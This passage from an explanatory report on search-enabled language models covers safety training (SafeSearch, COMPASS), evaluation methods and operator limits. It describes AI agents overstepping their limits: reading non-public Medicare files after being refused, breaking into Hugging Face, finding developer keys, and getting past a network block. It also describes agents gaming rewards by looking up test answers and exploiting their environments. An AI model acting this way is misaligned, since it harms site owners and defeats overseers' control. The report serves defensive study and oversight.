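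| Version of the model | RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming | HotpotQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 16.2% | 14.3% | 81.7% | 19.7% |
| One fixed search | 44.3% | 51.0% | 87.3% | 30.9% |
| Chooses its own searches | 29.1% | 27.3% | 83.9% | 28.1% |
| Trained to search for correct answers | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% | 38.3% |
| Trained with SafeSearch | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 39.8% |

Access to search alone made the model more harmful, and fixed search made it the most harmful because it gave the model retrieved text on every request. Zhan and colleagues give the example of a question about tracking someone without their consent. A model without search refuses, but a search agent may look up court cases, perhaps for a good reason, and then summarise the tracking methods they describe.

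The effect of search varied between models. When the larger Qwen-2.5-14B chose its own searches, its rate of harmful responses on RRB rose only from 10.5% to 11.8%, and on StrongREJECT it fell slightly.

Training for correct answers did not always raise the harmful rates either. The fourth row of the table comes from a training method called PPO. With GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same question, the trained agent's harmful rates were 23.0%, 20.0% and 78.8%, all lower than the untrained agent's. The team held models closer to their starting point with GRPO, which may explain part of the difference. Search training can therefore weaken refusals, but the training method affects whether it does.

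SafeSearch mixes ordinary questions with harmful requests during training. For the harmful requests, the reward is

safety reward = 0.5 × (answer score + 0.01 × sum of query scores)

A harmful answer scores −1.5, and a safe one scores from 1 to 4 depending on how helpful it is. A helpful safe answer might explain the law on tracking people and suggest where to get advice. Each safe query scores 1 and each unsafe query scores −3.5, with later queries counting slightly less.

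Although the query scores have a tiny weight, removing them raised the harmful rate on RRB from 2.2% to 8.9%. When the team removed both the query scores and the reward for helpfulness, the model stayed safe mainly by refusing, and its average helpfulness fell to between 1.4 and 1.8 out of 4.

Much of SafeSearch's improvement came with less searching. The model trained only for correct answers searched on 63% to 73% of the harmful requests, compared with 5% to 22% for the SafeSearch version. Adding filters to the model trained only for correct answers helped much less. Blocking unsafe queries cut its rate of harmful responses on RRB from 32.4% to 30.5%, and removing unsafe documents cut it to 31.7%. SafeSearch worked less well on a smaller model with three billion weights, which still gave harmful responses to 48.9% of the WildTeaming requests.

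*COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou et al., 2026) addresses harmful requests that a model splits into innocent-looking searches. Each query may pass a filter even when the combined results answer a question the model should have refused.

COMPASS first explores many possible sequences of searches for a harmful request. A second model scores each step by how well it conceals the harmful aim and how close it comes to achieving it. When a sequence ends in a harmful answer, software finds the earliest risky step and asks the original model to write a safer one. Training then uses these pairs of steps:

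loss = −log σ( β × (change in log-probability of the safe step − change in log-probability of the risky step) )

The loss measures each change from the model's starting point, σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training separates the two steps. The loss falls as the model favours the safe step more. The method corrects the step where the search first went wrong, along with later steps and the final answer.

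| Version | Qwen-7B: harmful | Qwen-7B: correct | Llama-8B: harmful | Llama-8B: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 45.9% | 29.7% | 19.1% | 33.7% |
| Untrained search agent | 52.1% | 28.4% | 27.3% | 30.1% |
| Search-R1 | 57.8% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 31.1% |
| SafeSearch | 20.0% | 33.1% | 24.8% | 31.2% |
| COMPASS | 18.0% | 35.3% | 14.6% | 34.1% |

These are averages over the same three sets of harmful requests and three sets of ordinary questions. COMPASS used 10,000 training examples, compared with about 91,000 for SafeSearch. COMPASS's lead in accuracy on the Qwen model comes entirely from Bamboogle, a set of only 125 questions, on which it got nine more right than Search-R1. If every question counted equally, Search-R1 would be slightly ahead, with 37.2% correct to COMPASS's 36.4%.

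The two studies report different safety results for SafeSearch. Zhan and colleagues found harmful rates of about 2% or less for their Qwen model, while Shen and colleagues found 18% to 23% for their version of it on the same sets of requests. The teams used different graders. The original model's harmful rate was also higher with Shen's grader than with Zhan's, but that gap was much smaller, so the grader alone may not explain the difference. Comparing rates within a study is more reliable than comparing them between studies.

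Both methods were tested only on small models with stored document collections. The tests measured harmful answers, but a model that refuses to explain how to commit a crime might still ignore a website's denial of access. Evidence about such behavior comes from tests and incidents in 2026.

### Looking up the answers to a test

A model with web access can find a benchmark's published answers instead of solving the problems. If the grader checks only the final answer, both approaches earn the same reward.

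Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI Agents* (2026) describes cheating by OpenAI's agents, including on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies AI agents, thought the cheating on those unrelated tasks mattered most. It suggests a broader tendency, whereas cheating in a hacking test is less surprising because the agent is supposed to exploit weaknesses.

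In the best-known case, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while completing a benchmark of cyber capability, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that an agent kept pursuing its assigned objective after escaping the test environment. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often research assistants look up answer keys, but it shows agents pursuing a test score outside the test environment.

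OpenAI's investigation also supports the concern about rewards. Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that, in one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment when their proper tools were missing or broken. Some earned positive rewards after doing so, which OpenAI says can reinforce the behaviour. Nakano and colleagues had described this process in 2021.

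Fortune's account of the same investigation (2026) adds that agents behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and a lot of time and computing power to spend on it. A short list of permitted sites combined with a large search budget can easily create those conditions. Operators who restrict sources should therefore make sure "I could not find this" is an acceptable result, both in training and in use.

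### The 2026 disclosures

In the Medicare case and most of the US activity OpenAI reviewed, the agents were doing research.

| Incident | What the agents were doing | What went beyond the task |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal, Australia | Researching medical spending | An agent opened non-public files and created a small file on the server |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Gathering public information | Agents posted the information elsewhere on the internet |
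| US Department of Education | Gathering public information | Agents found developer keys for government data; researchers also reported a failed hacking attempt |
| Hugging Face | Taking a test of hacking ability | Agents broke into a real company's systems |

The Australian case is the clearest example of research turning into unauthorised action. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and messages released by the Australian government. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then entered a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Without using an account or password, it read parts of internal program files and settings, and created and read back a test file. OpenAI found no evidence that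 the agent had opened patient records, taken credentials or deleted anything.

*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, an earlier article in the same magazine, quoted Prime Minister Anthony Albanese saying the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the agent's contact with three other sites, including the institute's, as entirely normal. Documents released later cast doubt on that description in the institute's case, even if the agent obtained only public information there.

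According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI said its models had "attempted to look up answers" and taken actions the company did not intend. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that OpenAI was training models to answer questions about Australian health data at the time, but also calls the exercise an evaluation. The difference matters because training could have rewarded a successful workaround.

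The case supports Hilton's view that capable models need little access to cause harm. But his bright line, a rule against training on tasks that require side effects, would have allowed this task, which needed only published statistics. Monitoring also failed to catch the problem quickly. OpenAI reviewed billions of runs and had recorded the breach by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened. It did not notify Australia until 10 September, and its email then sat unread for about a day and a half in an inbox for security tips from the public.

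The US disclosures involved less serious access. Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) reports that agents also used Census Bureau data, and that OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials or changes to SEC systems. Most of the activity OpenAI had reviewed was routine research, in which agents went to government websites because those sites were authoritative. An allowlist of official domains would have let the agents contact them.

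Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported the attempted hack of a site belonging to the education department's civil rights office. OpenAI had not confirmed the attempt when it disclosed the other incidents. The department found no effect on its website or databases. Transluce also found activity aimed at other federal and state agencies, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

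Hours after the disclosure, OpenAI said it had paused training of its latest models (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, 2026). *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) gave a more recent trigger for the pause. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and queried an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the run. An outside chatbot can receive whatever the agent sends, so even this kind of look-up needs permission.

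### Practical limits and what they cost

An operator can counter each of these problems with limits in the harness, on the network and on the accounts the model uses.

| Limit | What it helps prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Search budget | Repeated attempts after useful sources run out | Some difficult questions go unanswered |
| Read-only credentials | Changes made through the operator's accounts | The model cannot submit forms or save its work |
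| No free construction of addresses | Unlinked pages and experiments with parameters | Some public databases become harder to use |
| Approval for new domains | Unexpected contact with unfamiliar sites | Delays and too many requests for approval |
| Complete logs | Unauthorised actions that nobody discovers | Storage, and another copy of private queries |
| A stop rule after a refusal | Attempts to get round a block | Some public pages stay closed by mistake |

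A search budget should cover page fetches, database calls and programs as well as searches, or the model can continue the same work through another tool. The budget limits how long the model can keep trying, but a single request can still do damage. WebGPT had a limit of 100 browsing actions. Shen and colleagues limited COMPASS to six steps because accuracy levelled off as they raised the limit. Their safer models averaged about three steps on harmful requests, compared with about five for Search-R1.

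Read-only credentials prevent writes only if the server enforces the restriction, so the operator should deny the model's account write permission instead of relying on an instruction not to write. The harness can keep keys out of the model's context by adding them after the model has written its call. It should also reject any key the model supplies, because the agents in the Department of Education case had found the keys themselves. These measures would not have stopped the Medicare agent, which used no account.

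Limiting which addresses the model can request deals with that problem more directly. Allowing only addresses that came from the user or a search is too strict for a structured database. The operator can offer a tool with a schema of permitted values and have the harness build the address. A model could still request medical spending by year and state, but it could not send arbitrary text to the server. But someone has to write and maintain a tool for each database, which is a lot of work for a general assistant that may need hundreds.

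Requiring approval for new domains lets a person question why a model researching health statistics has requested access to a file-sharing service. Approval helps little when the domain is familiar. An Australian reviewer would probably have approved the Medicare portal because it was a sensible source for the question. Approval also suits conversations better than training, where a person has no time to review requests from billions of runs. During training, unapproved domains should stay blocked.

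Logs need to record requests from every tool, the replies, redirects, refused connections and any programs the model ran. The model should not be able to edit the logs. Logs are much more useful if software checks them during the run. The Medicare records, for example, were discovered only in a later review. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI called for safeguards that work as fast as the agents do.

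A stop rule needs to distinguish a refusal from a fault. The model can retry an overloaded server or look elsewhere for a copy of a missing page. But if a site requires a login or forbids access, the harness should block further attempts to reach that material and make the model report the refusal. The model can still look for the same statistic in another public source, but it should not look for another way into the closed one. Repeated refusals from different organisations should end the task.

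Some sites refuse automated visitors even when their pages are public, so a rule to stop when refused will sometimes prevent a harmless look-up. The user can then open the page personally or ask its owner for access. For most questions, having a clear rule is worth that inconvenience.

### Low-risk tool or first stage of autonomy

Good evidence supports the view that search is low-risk. Most of the US activity OpenAI reviewed was routine, and Marles called the impact of the Medicare breach relatively minor. The agent in that breach was an internal one that lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. An ordinary search tool, which sends a query to a search company and reads stored pages, gives a model far fewer ways to act. It can still return false information or leak a private query, but the model cannot use it to send requests of its own design to a government server.

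The opposing view is that a search tool already runs the same loop as an agent. The Medicare case strongly supports this, because the agent began with an ordinary research question and needed no password. Products have also moved from search toward agents. Hilton told Patrick that he handed a chat version of WebGPT to a colleague and that it eventually became ChatGPT. ChatGPT now has an agent mode that can act on websites.

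The number of runs also makes rare failures important. If one run in 100 million led to unauthorised access, two billion runs would still produce about 20 cases. That rate is hypothetical, and nobody has published a reliable one. A few thousand test questions without an incident are too few for a developer to dismiss the risk.

The low-risk view is convincing for a tool that reads from a search index or a closed collection and cannot send requests anywhere else, but much less so for a model that writes its own requests to live sites, particularly during training that rewards only the answer. An operator should treat such a model as an agent from the start, even if it only looks things up. Hilton was right that heavy restrictions hinder research, but they hinder a finished service that answers questions about benefits or drug labels much less, because it rarely needs open access to the web.

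## Testing the system before and after release

An operator who has chosen the sources, screened the queries and limited the model's actions still has to test whether these measures work. An error rate alone does not show what to repair. A model may give an outdated fee because it never searched, because the search missed the right page, or because it misread the page, and each problem needs a different fix.

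### Scoring each stage from the log

The table splits a search into stages that the operator can score separately. The example question is how much it costs to register a UK company online. GOV.UK lists a fee of £100 online and £124 by post.

| Stage | What the log should contain | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to search | A search whenever the answer may have changed or the model does not know it | The model gives an old fee from memory |
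| Query | The right subject and every condition the user set | The model searches for the cost of setting up a charity |
| Retrieval | The needed page, among the results or the pages opened | The results contain only blogs with last year's fee |
| Reading | An answer that matches the page | The model answers £124 |
| Citation | A link to a page that supports the sentence | The model answers £100 but cites a page about annual accounts |
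| Actions | Only requests the operator permits | The model starts filling in the registration form |

Before the test, someone has to write down the right answer to each question and the pages that contain it. Software can then check retrieval by comparing the addresses of those pages with the addresses the search returned. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) uses relevance labels from human annotators in this way, so it doesn't need a model to determine whether the search missed a document or the agent failed to use it.

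One early mistake can cause several later ones. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) therefore labels each failed run by the earliest stage at which the error became unrecoverable. On BrowseComp, the test of finding obscure facts, about 78% of failed runs became unrecoverable while the agent was choosing a search direction.

Each stage should also be scored only on the questions that reach it. Suppose 200 questions need a search, and the model searches on 180 of them, retrieves the needed page for 150 and reads it correctly for 141. Its reading accuracy is 94% (141 of 150), not 70.5% (141 of 200). Perfect reading would add nine right answers, while perfect retrieval would add about 28 at the same reading accuracy, so the operator should work on retrieval first. *Inspire* (2026), a test of literature search, treats retrieval as a hard limit on performance, because an agent cannot use a paper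 that never appeared in its results.

On every run, including those that end in a right answer, testers should score whether the model stayed within its permissions. A model that finds the correct figure in a part of a website it isn't allowed to access has still failed. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) labels the actions that agents executed in both successful and failed runs. The test harness should supply a record of the actions executed in each run.

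### Where searches go wrong

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions in six languages, each based on a BBC article published the same day. The chatbots answered 88.1% correctly. Three models, including one of the six tested, then sorted the 1,497 errors by cause.

In 38.8% of the errors, the chatbot found nothing relevant enough. In another 32.7%, it found a page on the right topic with different details. For example, one question came from a Hindi article that gave Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, but English pages gave 10–12%. The chatbot misread the right page in only 3.3% of the errors and overrode the evidence it had retrieved in 8.2%.

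These causes are less certain than the error count. All three graders chose the same cause for only 54.5% of the errors. In a separate check of free-text answers, three graders agreed 94.7% of the time on whether the answer was right. An operator who uses a model to sort failures should therefore also read a sample of the failures.

Retrieval is not always the weakest stage. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tests whether agents can find papers that inspire new research. About two-thirds of the relevant papers an agent saw came from its first search, but the agents then left many good papers out of their final rankings. In one log, follow-up searches narrowed to a subtopic and missed relevant papers that a single search had ranked in its top 30.

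*SearchAtlas* (2026) helps locate this kind of failure by linking each query to the earlier results, failed searches or prior knowledge behind it. The links can reveal a condition in the question that the answer did not account for, or a guess from memory that no result supported. A model creates the links, so they can be wrong.

Failures to search can be intermittent. In January 2026, hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, *Wired* asked ChatGPT about the capture, and ChatGPT said it had not happened. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that two days later ChatGPT searched and answered the same question correctly. The Review attributes the change to inconsistent decisions about when to search, since OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. But more news coverage had also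 appeared by then, so asking the same question several times within an hour would be a better test of consistency.

### Comparisons that isolate a cause

A log shows where a run failed, but the operator may need an experiment to find out why. Each comparison in the table changes one thing and keeps the model, instructions and questions the same, except when the question is what changes.

| Comparison | What it measures | What to score |
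|---|---|---|
| Search off and on | Whether searching helps | Accuracy, safety and cost |
| Open web and allowlist | What the restriction prevents and what it causes | Right, wrong and missing answers |
| Clean and planted results | Resistance to hostile pages | False claims repeated and planted instructions followed |
| Answerable and unanswerable questions | Whether the model abstains at the right time | Correct answers and correct abstentions, separately |
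| Service working and failing | Whether the model reports a fault honestly | Invented answers, false claims that nothing exists, and repeated calls |

Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave four models the same 1,000 real prompts. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 83%. The team then turned search off and repeated the prompts on which each model had searched. Search raised GPT-5.3-chat's factual score from 2.81 to 3.50 out of 5, but Claude's score was slightly lower with search (3.29) than without it (3.41).

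That design can detect unnecessary searches but not all missed ones. To find the rest, the tester also has to force a search on the prompts where the model chose not to search. If the answer improves, the model probably should have searched.

In the allowlist comparison, total scores can hide most of the effect. Suppose a model answers 170 of 200 questions correctly with the open web and 164 with the allowlist. The restriction might have corrected 14 wrong answers and made 20 correct ones wrong. Those 34 questions are worth reading because they show which sites the list is missing and which bad pages it kept out. If the restriction made no real difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 39% of the time, so this test would not show whether the list had reduced accuracy.

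Testers should ask the model the same questions with and without planted pages in the search results, as in the SafeSearch tests. Unanswerable questions should resemble the answerable ones in subject and length, as in OverSearchQA. Suzgun and colleagues also added a false detail to accurate news questions and included an answer option for insufficient information. Models that had scored 88% to 96% on the original questions scored 19% to 70% on the altered ones. According to *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, a summary of the study, GPT-5 scored lowest and Grok 4 scored highest. With six options, random guessing would score about 17%.

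To test how the system handles a failing service, the developer can make the harness return an error, an empty list or no reply, without touching the real service, and check that the answer distinguishes a failed search from one that found nothing. The test should also make the service fail halfway through a chain of calls, when the model has enough partial results to write a plausible answer.

### Search and safety in WildSEEK

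Comparing answers with and without search can measure safety as well as accuracy. In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) selected 3,077 questions that real people had asked chatbots, mostly on sensitive subjects such as health, money, law and personal safety. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered them with search off and with search forced on. GPT-5.4-mini graded the answers on six criteria.

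| Criterion | What counts as a failure | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bias | Treating American rules or prices as universal when the user named no country | 9.1% | 13.1% |
| Sycophancy | Flattering the user, accepting a doubtful premise or leaving out unwelcome evidence | 9.0% | 19.1% |
| Overreliance | Giving personal, high-stakes advice without a disclaimer or referral | 16.0% | 13.9% |
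| Vulnerable users | Giving advice that could harm groups such as children or people with mental illness | 9.6% | 10.5% |
| Anthropomorphism | Implying that the model has feelings or an inner life | 4.6% | 3.5% |
| Dual use | Giving practical help towards causing harm | 4.7% | 4.4% |
| All six | | 8.8% | 10.8% |

The averages combine opposite results from different models. The paper's rates for each model, weighted by the number of factual and analytical questions, imply that search cut Gemini's overall failure rate from about 10.1% to 6.2%, but raised GPT-5.4's slightly from 5.9% to 6.7% and Claude's from 10.6% to 19.4%. Claude's sycophancy rate rose from about 9% to 44%.

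Ceron and colleagues' table shows that search clearly reduced sycophancy for Gemini, but that average sycophancy more than doubled. They nevertheless write that search clearly reduced sycophancy overall. Their significance tests checked only for reductions in failures, so could not have detected an increase. Their broader conclusion, that search does not consistently reduce safety failures, fits the results better.

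The size of Claude's increase needs an independent check, because the team compared the grader with human labels for sycophancy on only 33 responses. Forcing a search on every question may also cause failures that would not occur if the model chose whether to search.

Search had little effect on accuracy either. On the factual questions, an automatic fact-checker scored GPT-5.4 at 0.890 out of 1 without search and 0.896 with it. Gemini improved from 0.867 to 0.916, and Claude fell from 0.878 to 0.852. Many of these questions concern settled facts, so search could help more in a service that answers questions about recent changes.

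### Auditing citations

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of statements in AI search answers that were unsupported. The share was 23% for Bing Chat, 31% each for You.com and Perplexity, and 47% for GPT-4.5, an average of 33% across the four systems. Press reports in 2025, such as BroBible's *Study*, described this as about a third of answers, rather than statements, lacking reliable support.

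The team asked nine search engines and research tools 303 questions. Of these, 168 were debate questions and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. Software split each answer into statements, and a model checked every statement against every source the answer listed. A statement counted as unsupported if it was relevant to the question and no listed source backed it. Citation accuracy was the share of citations that led to a page supporting the sentence that cited it.

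In the paper's worked example, one of the six relevant statements is unsupported, so the unsupported rate is 17%. Four of the answer's seven citations lead to a supporting page, so citation accuracy is 57%. A sentence can therefore have support somewhere in the source list but link to a page that doesn't support it.

| System | Relevant statements per answer | Unsupported | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
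| GPT-5 deep research | About 124 | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| You.com deep research | About 24 | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5 web search | About 14 | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| Perplexity deep research | About 7 | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | About 5 | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Gemini deep research | About 3 | 53.6% | 50.3% |

GPT-5 deep research had by far the lowest rate of unsupported statements, but its reports were so long that each contained about 15 of them, compared with about seven in each Perplexity report. A reader who intends to check everything may care more about the number of unsupported statements than the rate.

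The highest rates of unsupported statements are doubtful. If 97.5% of Perplexity's relevant statements had no support in any listed source, it is hard to see how 58% of its citations could be accurate, unless most of the accurate citations were attached to statements the grader had marked irrelevant. The grader's verdicts on support also correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62). The team could not read about 15% of the pages, so a statement supported only by those pages would have counted as unsupported.

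Newer audits include *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), on Reddit's own AI search tool, and *OpenBioRQ* (2026), on citations to biomedical research. The table compares their results with those of Amani and colleagues.

| Audit | Sample | What counts as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amani and colleagues | Claims in answers from four companies' chatbots and models | No cited or retrieved page supports the claim | At least 15% to 20% of claims |
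| *The Wisdom of the Loudest* | 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers | The evidence from Reddit does not support the claim | 28.8% with one checker, 11.0% with another |
| *OpenBioRQ* | 4,649 citations to real papers or trials by three models | The source does not support the claim | 15.9% of citations, and another 46.7% gave only partial support |

In the Reddit Answers results, the share of claims flagged as unsupported depended heavily on the checker. One checker flagged more than twice as many of the same claims as the other, and they agreed that a claim was unsupported in only 8.7% of cases. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) found that giving the checker only the start of a source passage inflated the unsupported rate severalfold. It also found that a threshold set to catch 90% of easy mismatches caught only 37% of the harder ones that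 people had labelled. An operator should therefore give the checker the full passage and calibrate it on hand-labelled examples from the permitted sources.

Amani and colleagues also found that between 14% and 53% of claims from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were supported only by a page the model had retrieved but not cited. A developer can fix those by correcting the link. If no retrieved page supports a claim, the system has to search again or remove the claim from the answer.

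Invented links seem to have become less common. Search Engine Land's *AI search engines often make up citations and answers* reports a 2025 study in which more than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 cited fabricated or broken addresses. Amani and colleagues later classified only 1% to 2% of cited addresses as fabricated. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the older one counts responses and includes broken links, while the newer one counts individual addresses. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes whether a source exists from whether it supports the claim. Software that only checks whether links open would pass every wrong citation in *OpenBioRQ*.

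### Why a private source list needs its own test

A public benchmark can help an operator choose a model, but it does not measure whether the operator's list of sources answers its users' questions. It also cannot show that two internal policies contradict each other, that the company's search tool ranks an old draft first, or that a permitted site now redirects elsewhere.

The rules that make a public benchmark fair can also exclude the questions an operator needs. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) bases its questions on recent news so that models cannot answer them from memory. It excludes questions about what a particular article says, because the model being tested may not find that article. But a company's staff will ask what particular documents say, such as how much leave the current policy allows. The benchmark also requires difficult questions that take several searches, while most staff questions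 may need only one.

An operator can start with a random sample of real questions, with private details removed. For each question, someone who knows the subject records the right answer and every permitted page that supports it, or notes that no permitted page does. The share of questions with a supporting page is the coverage in the earlier error formula. Questions written from the permitted pages would make coverage look complete, as the CitizenQuery questions would for GOV.UK. The operator should keep part of the sample out of development, because a team that tests the system on the questions it used to adjust the prompt will overestimate how well the system works.

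### How many test questions are enough

If a system makes 12 errors on 200 questions, its measured error rate is 6%. Another 200 questions from the same users would probably give a slightly different figure. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

interval = [ p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.06 and n = 200, the interval runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%. The operator could not justify promising an error rate below 5% on this evidence.

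The operator needs a larger sample to find the cause of the errors, because only the failures help identify it. If 8 of the 12 errors came from retrieval, the 95% confidence interval for retrieval's share would run from about 39% to 86%. Small improvements are also hard to confirm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 6% to 4%, the operator would need about 1,900 questions per version if the two versions answered different questions. Fewer are usually enough if both answer the same questions.

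A system that passes every trial in a test may still fail later. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. With 300 trials, that chance is 5% when r is about 1%. So after 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. For large samples, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

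The trials have to be independent. If the 300 trials are 60 questions asked five times each, and the model always responds to a given question in the same way, the test has only 60 independent trials and the limit is about 4.9%.

The inference fails for a different reason when an attacker adapts. The calculation assumes that tested and future attempts are like random draws from the same collection, but an adaptive attacker looks for whatever the test left out, keeps what nearly works, and tries again. Even an attacker who learns nothing would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts if each had a 1% chance of success. An attacker who improves may do far better. Ou and colleagues' trained attack, for example, succeeded about seven times as often as the best older method.

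A security test should therefore give skilled testers a description of the defences and time to revise their attacks. The operator can report how long the testers tried and what they achieved. If no attack succeeded, the operator should not present that as evidence that at most 1% of future attacks will succeed.

### What to watch after release

Release test results go out of date because users ask new questions, websites change, and suppliers update their models. The signals in the table can reveal problems before users report them.

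| Signal | Possible causes | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| More empty results | A service fault, a gap in the source list or a new subject among users | Repeat some of the queries by hand and check the error codes |
| Repeated queries | The model has lost track, or the sources lack the answer | Read the logs and check whether the model should have abstained |
| New domains | A redirect, a changed filter or a link planted in a page | Block the domain until someone has reviewed it |
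| Dead or changed sources | The publisher moved, revised or withdrew the page | Update the source list and the expected answers |
| A shift after a model update | The new model searches, reads or abstains differently | Rerun the fixed test and compare every stage |

The number of empty search results normally varies from day to day. If 5% of 2,000 daily searches usually return nothing, the operator should expect about 100 empty results a day, with most days between 80 and 120. A day with 140 is worth investigating. A smaller rise may still matter if it is concentrated in one subject, so the operator should also count empty results by subject and by source.

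A fall in empty results can also be a bad sign. The search may have started returning loosely related pages, or the model may have started answering from memory instead of searching. Counting searches, abstentions and unsupported claims alongside empty results helps distinguish these problems from a real improvement.

Running a small set of fixed questions every day helps the operator distinguish a change in the system from a change in what users ask. The operator needs to update the expected answers when the facts change. If GOV.UK raised the company registration fee, a correct system would start failing a test that still expected £100. Checking for broken links is not enough to catch such changes, because a page can change while its address stays the same. Saving a dated copy of each important page lets the operator see which sentence changed and retest the questions that depend on it.

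Model updates need a full retest even when the instructions and sources stay the same. When Amani and colleagues gave o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, it searched on 478 of the 1,000 prompts, compared with 140 for GPT-5.3-chat. Switching from GPT-5.3-chat to o4-mini could therefore more than triple the operator's searches, their cost and the number of queries that leave the organisation.

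If the supplier allows it, the operator can fix the model version and choose when to update. The operator can then run the new version on the test set and release it to a small share of users first, which limits the damage from any problem the test missed. The old version should stay available until the new one has handled enough real questions to compare their error rates.
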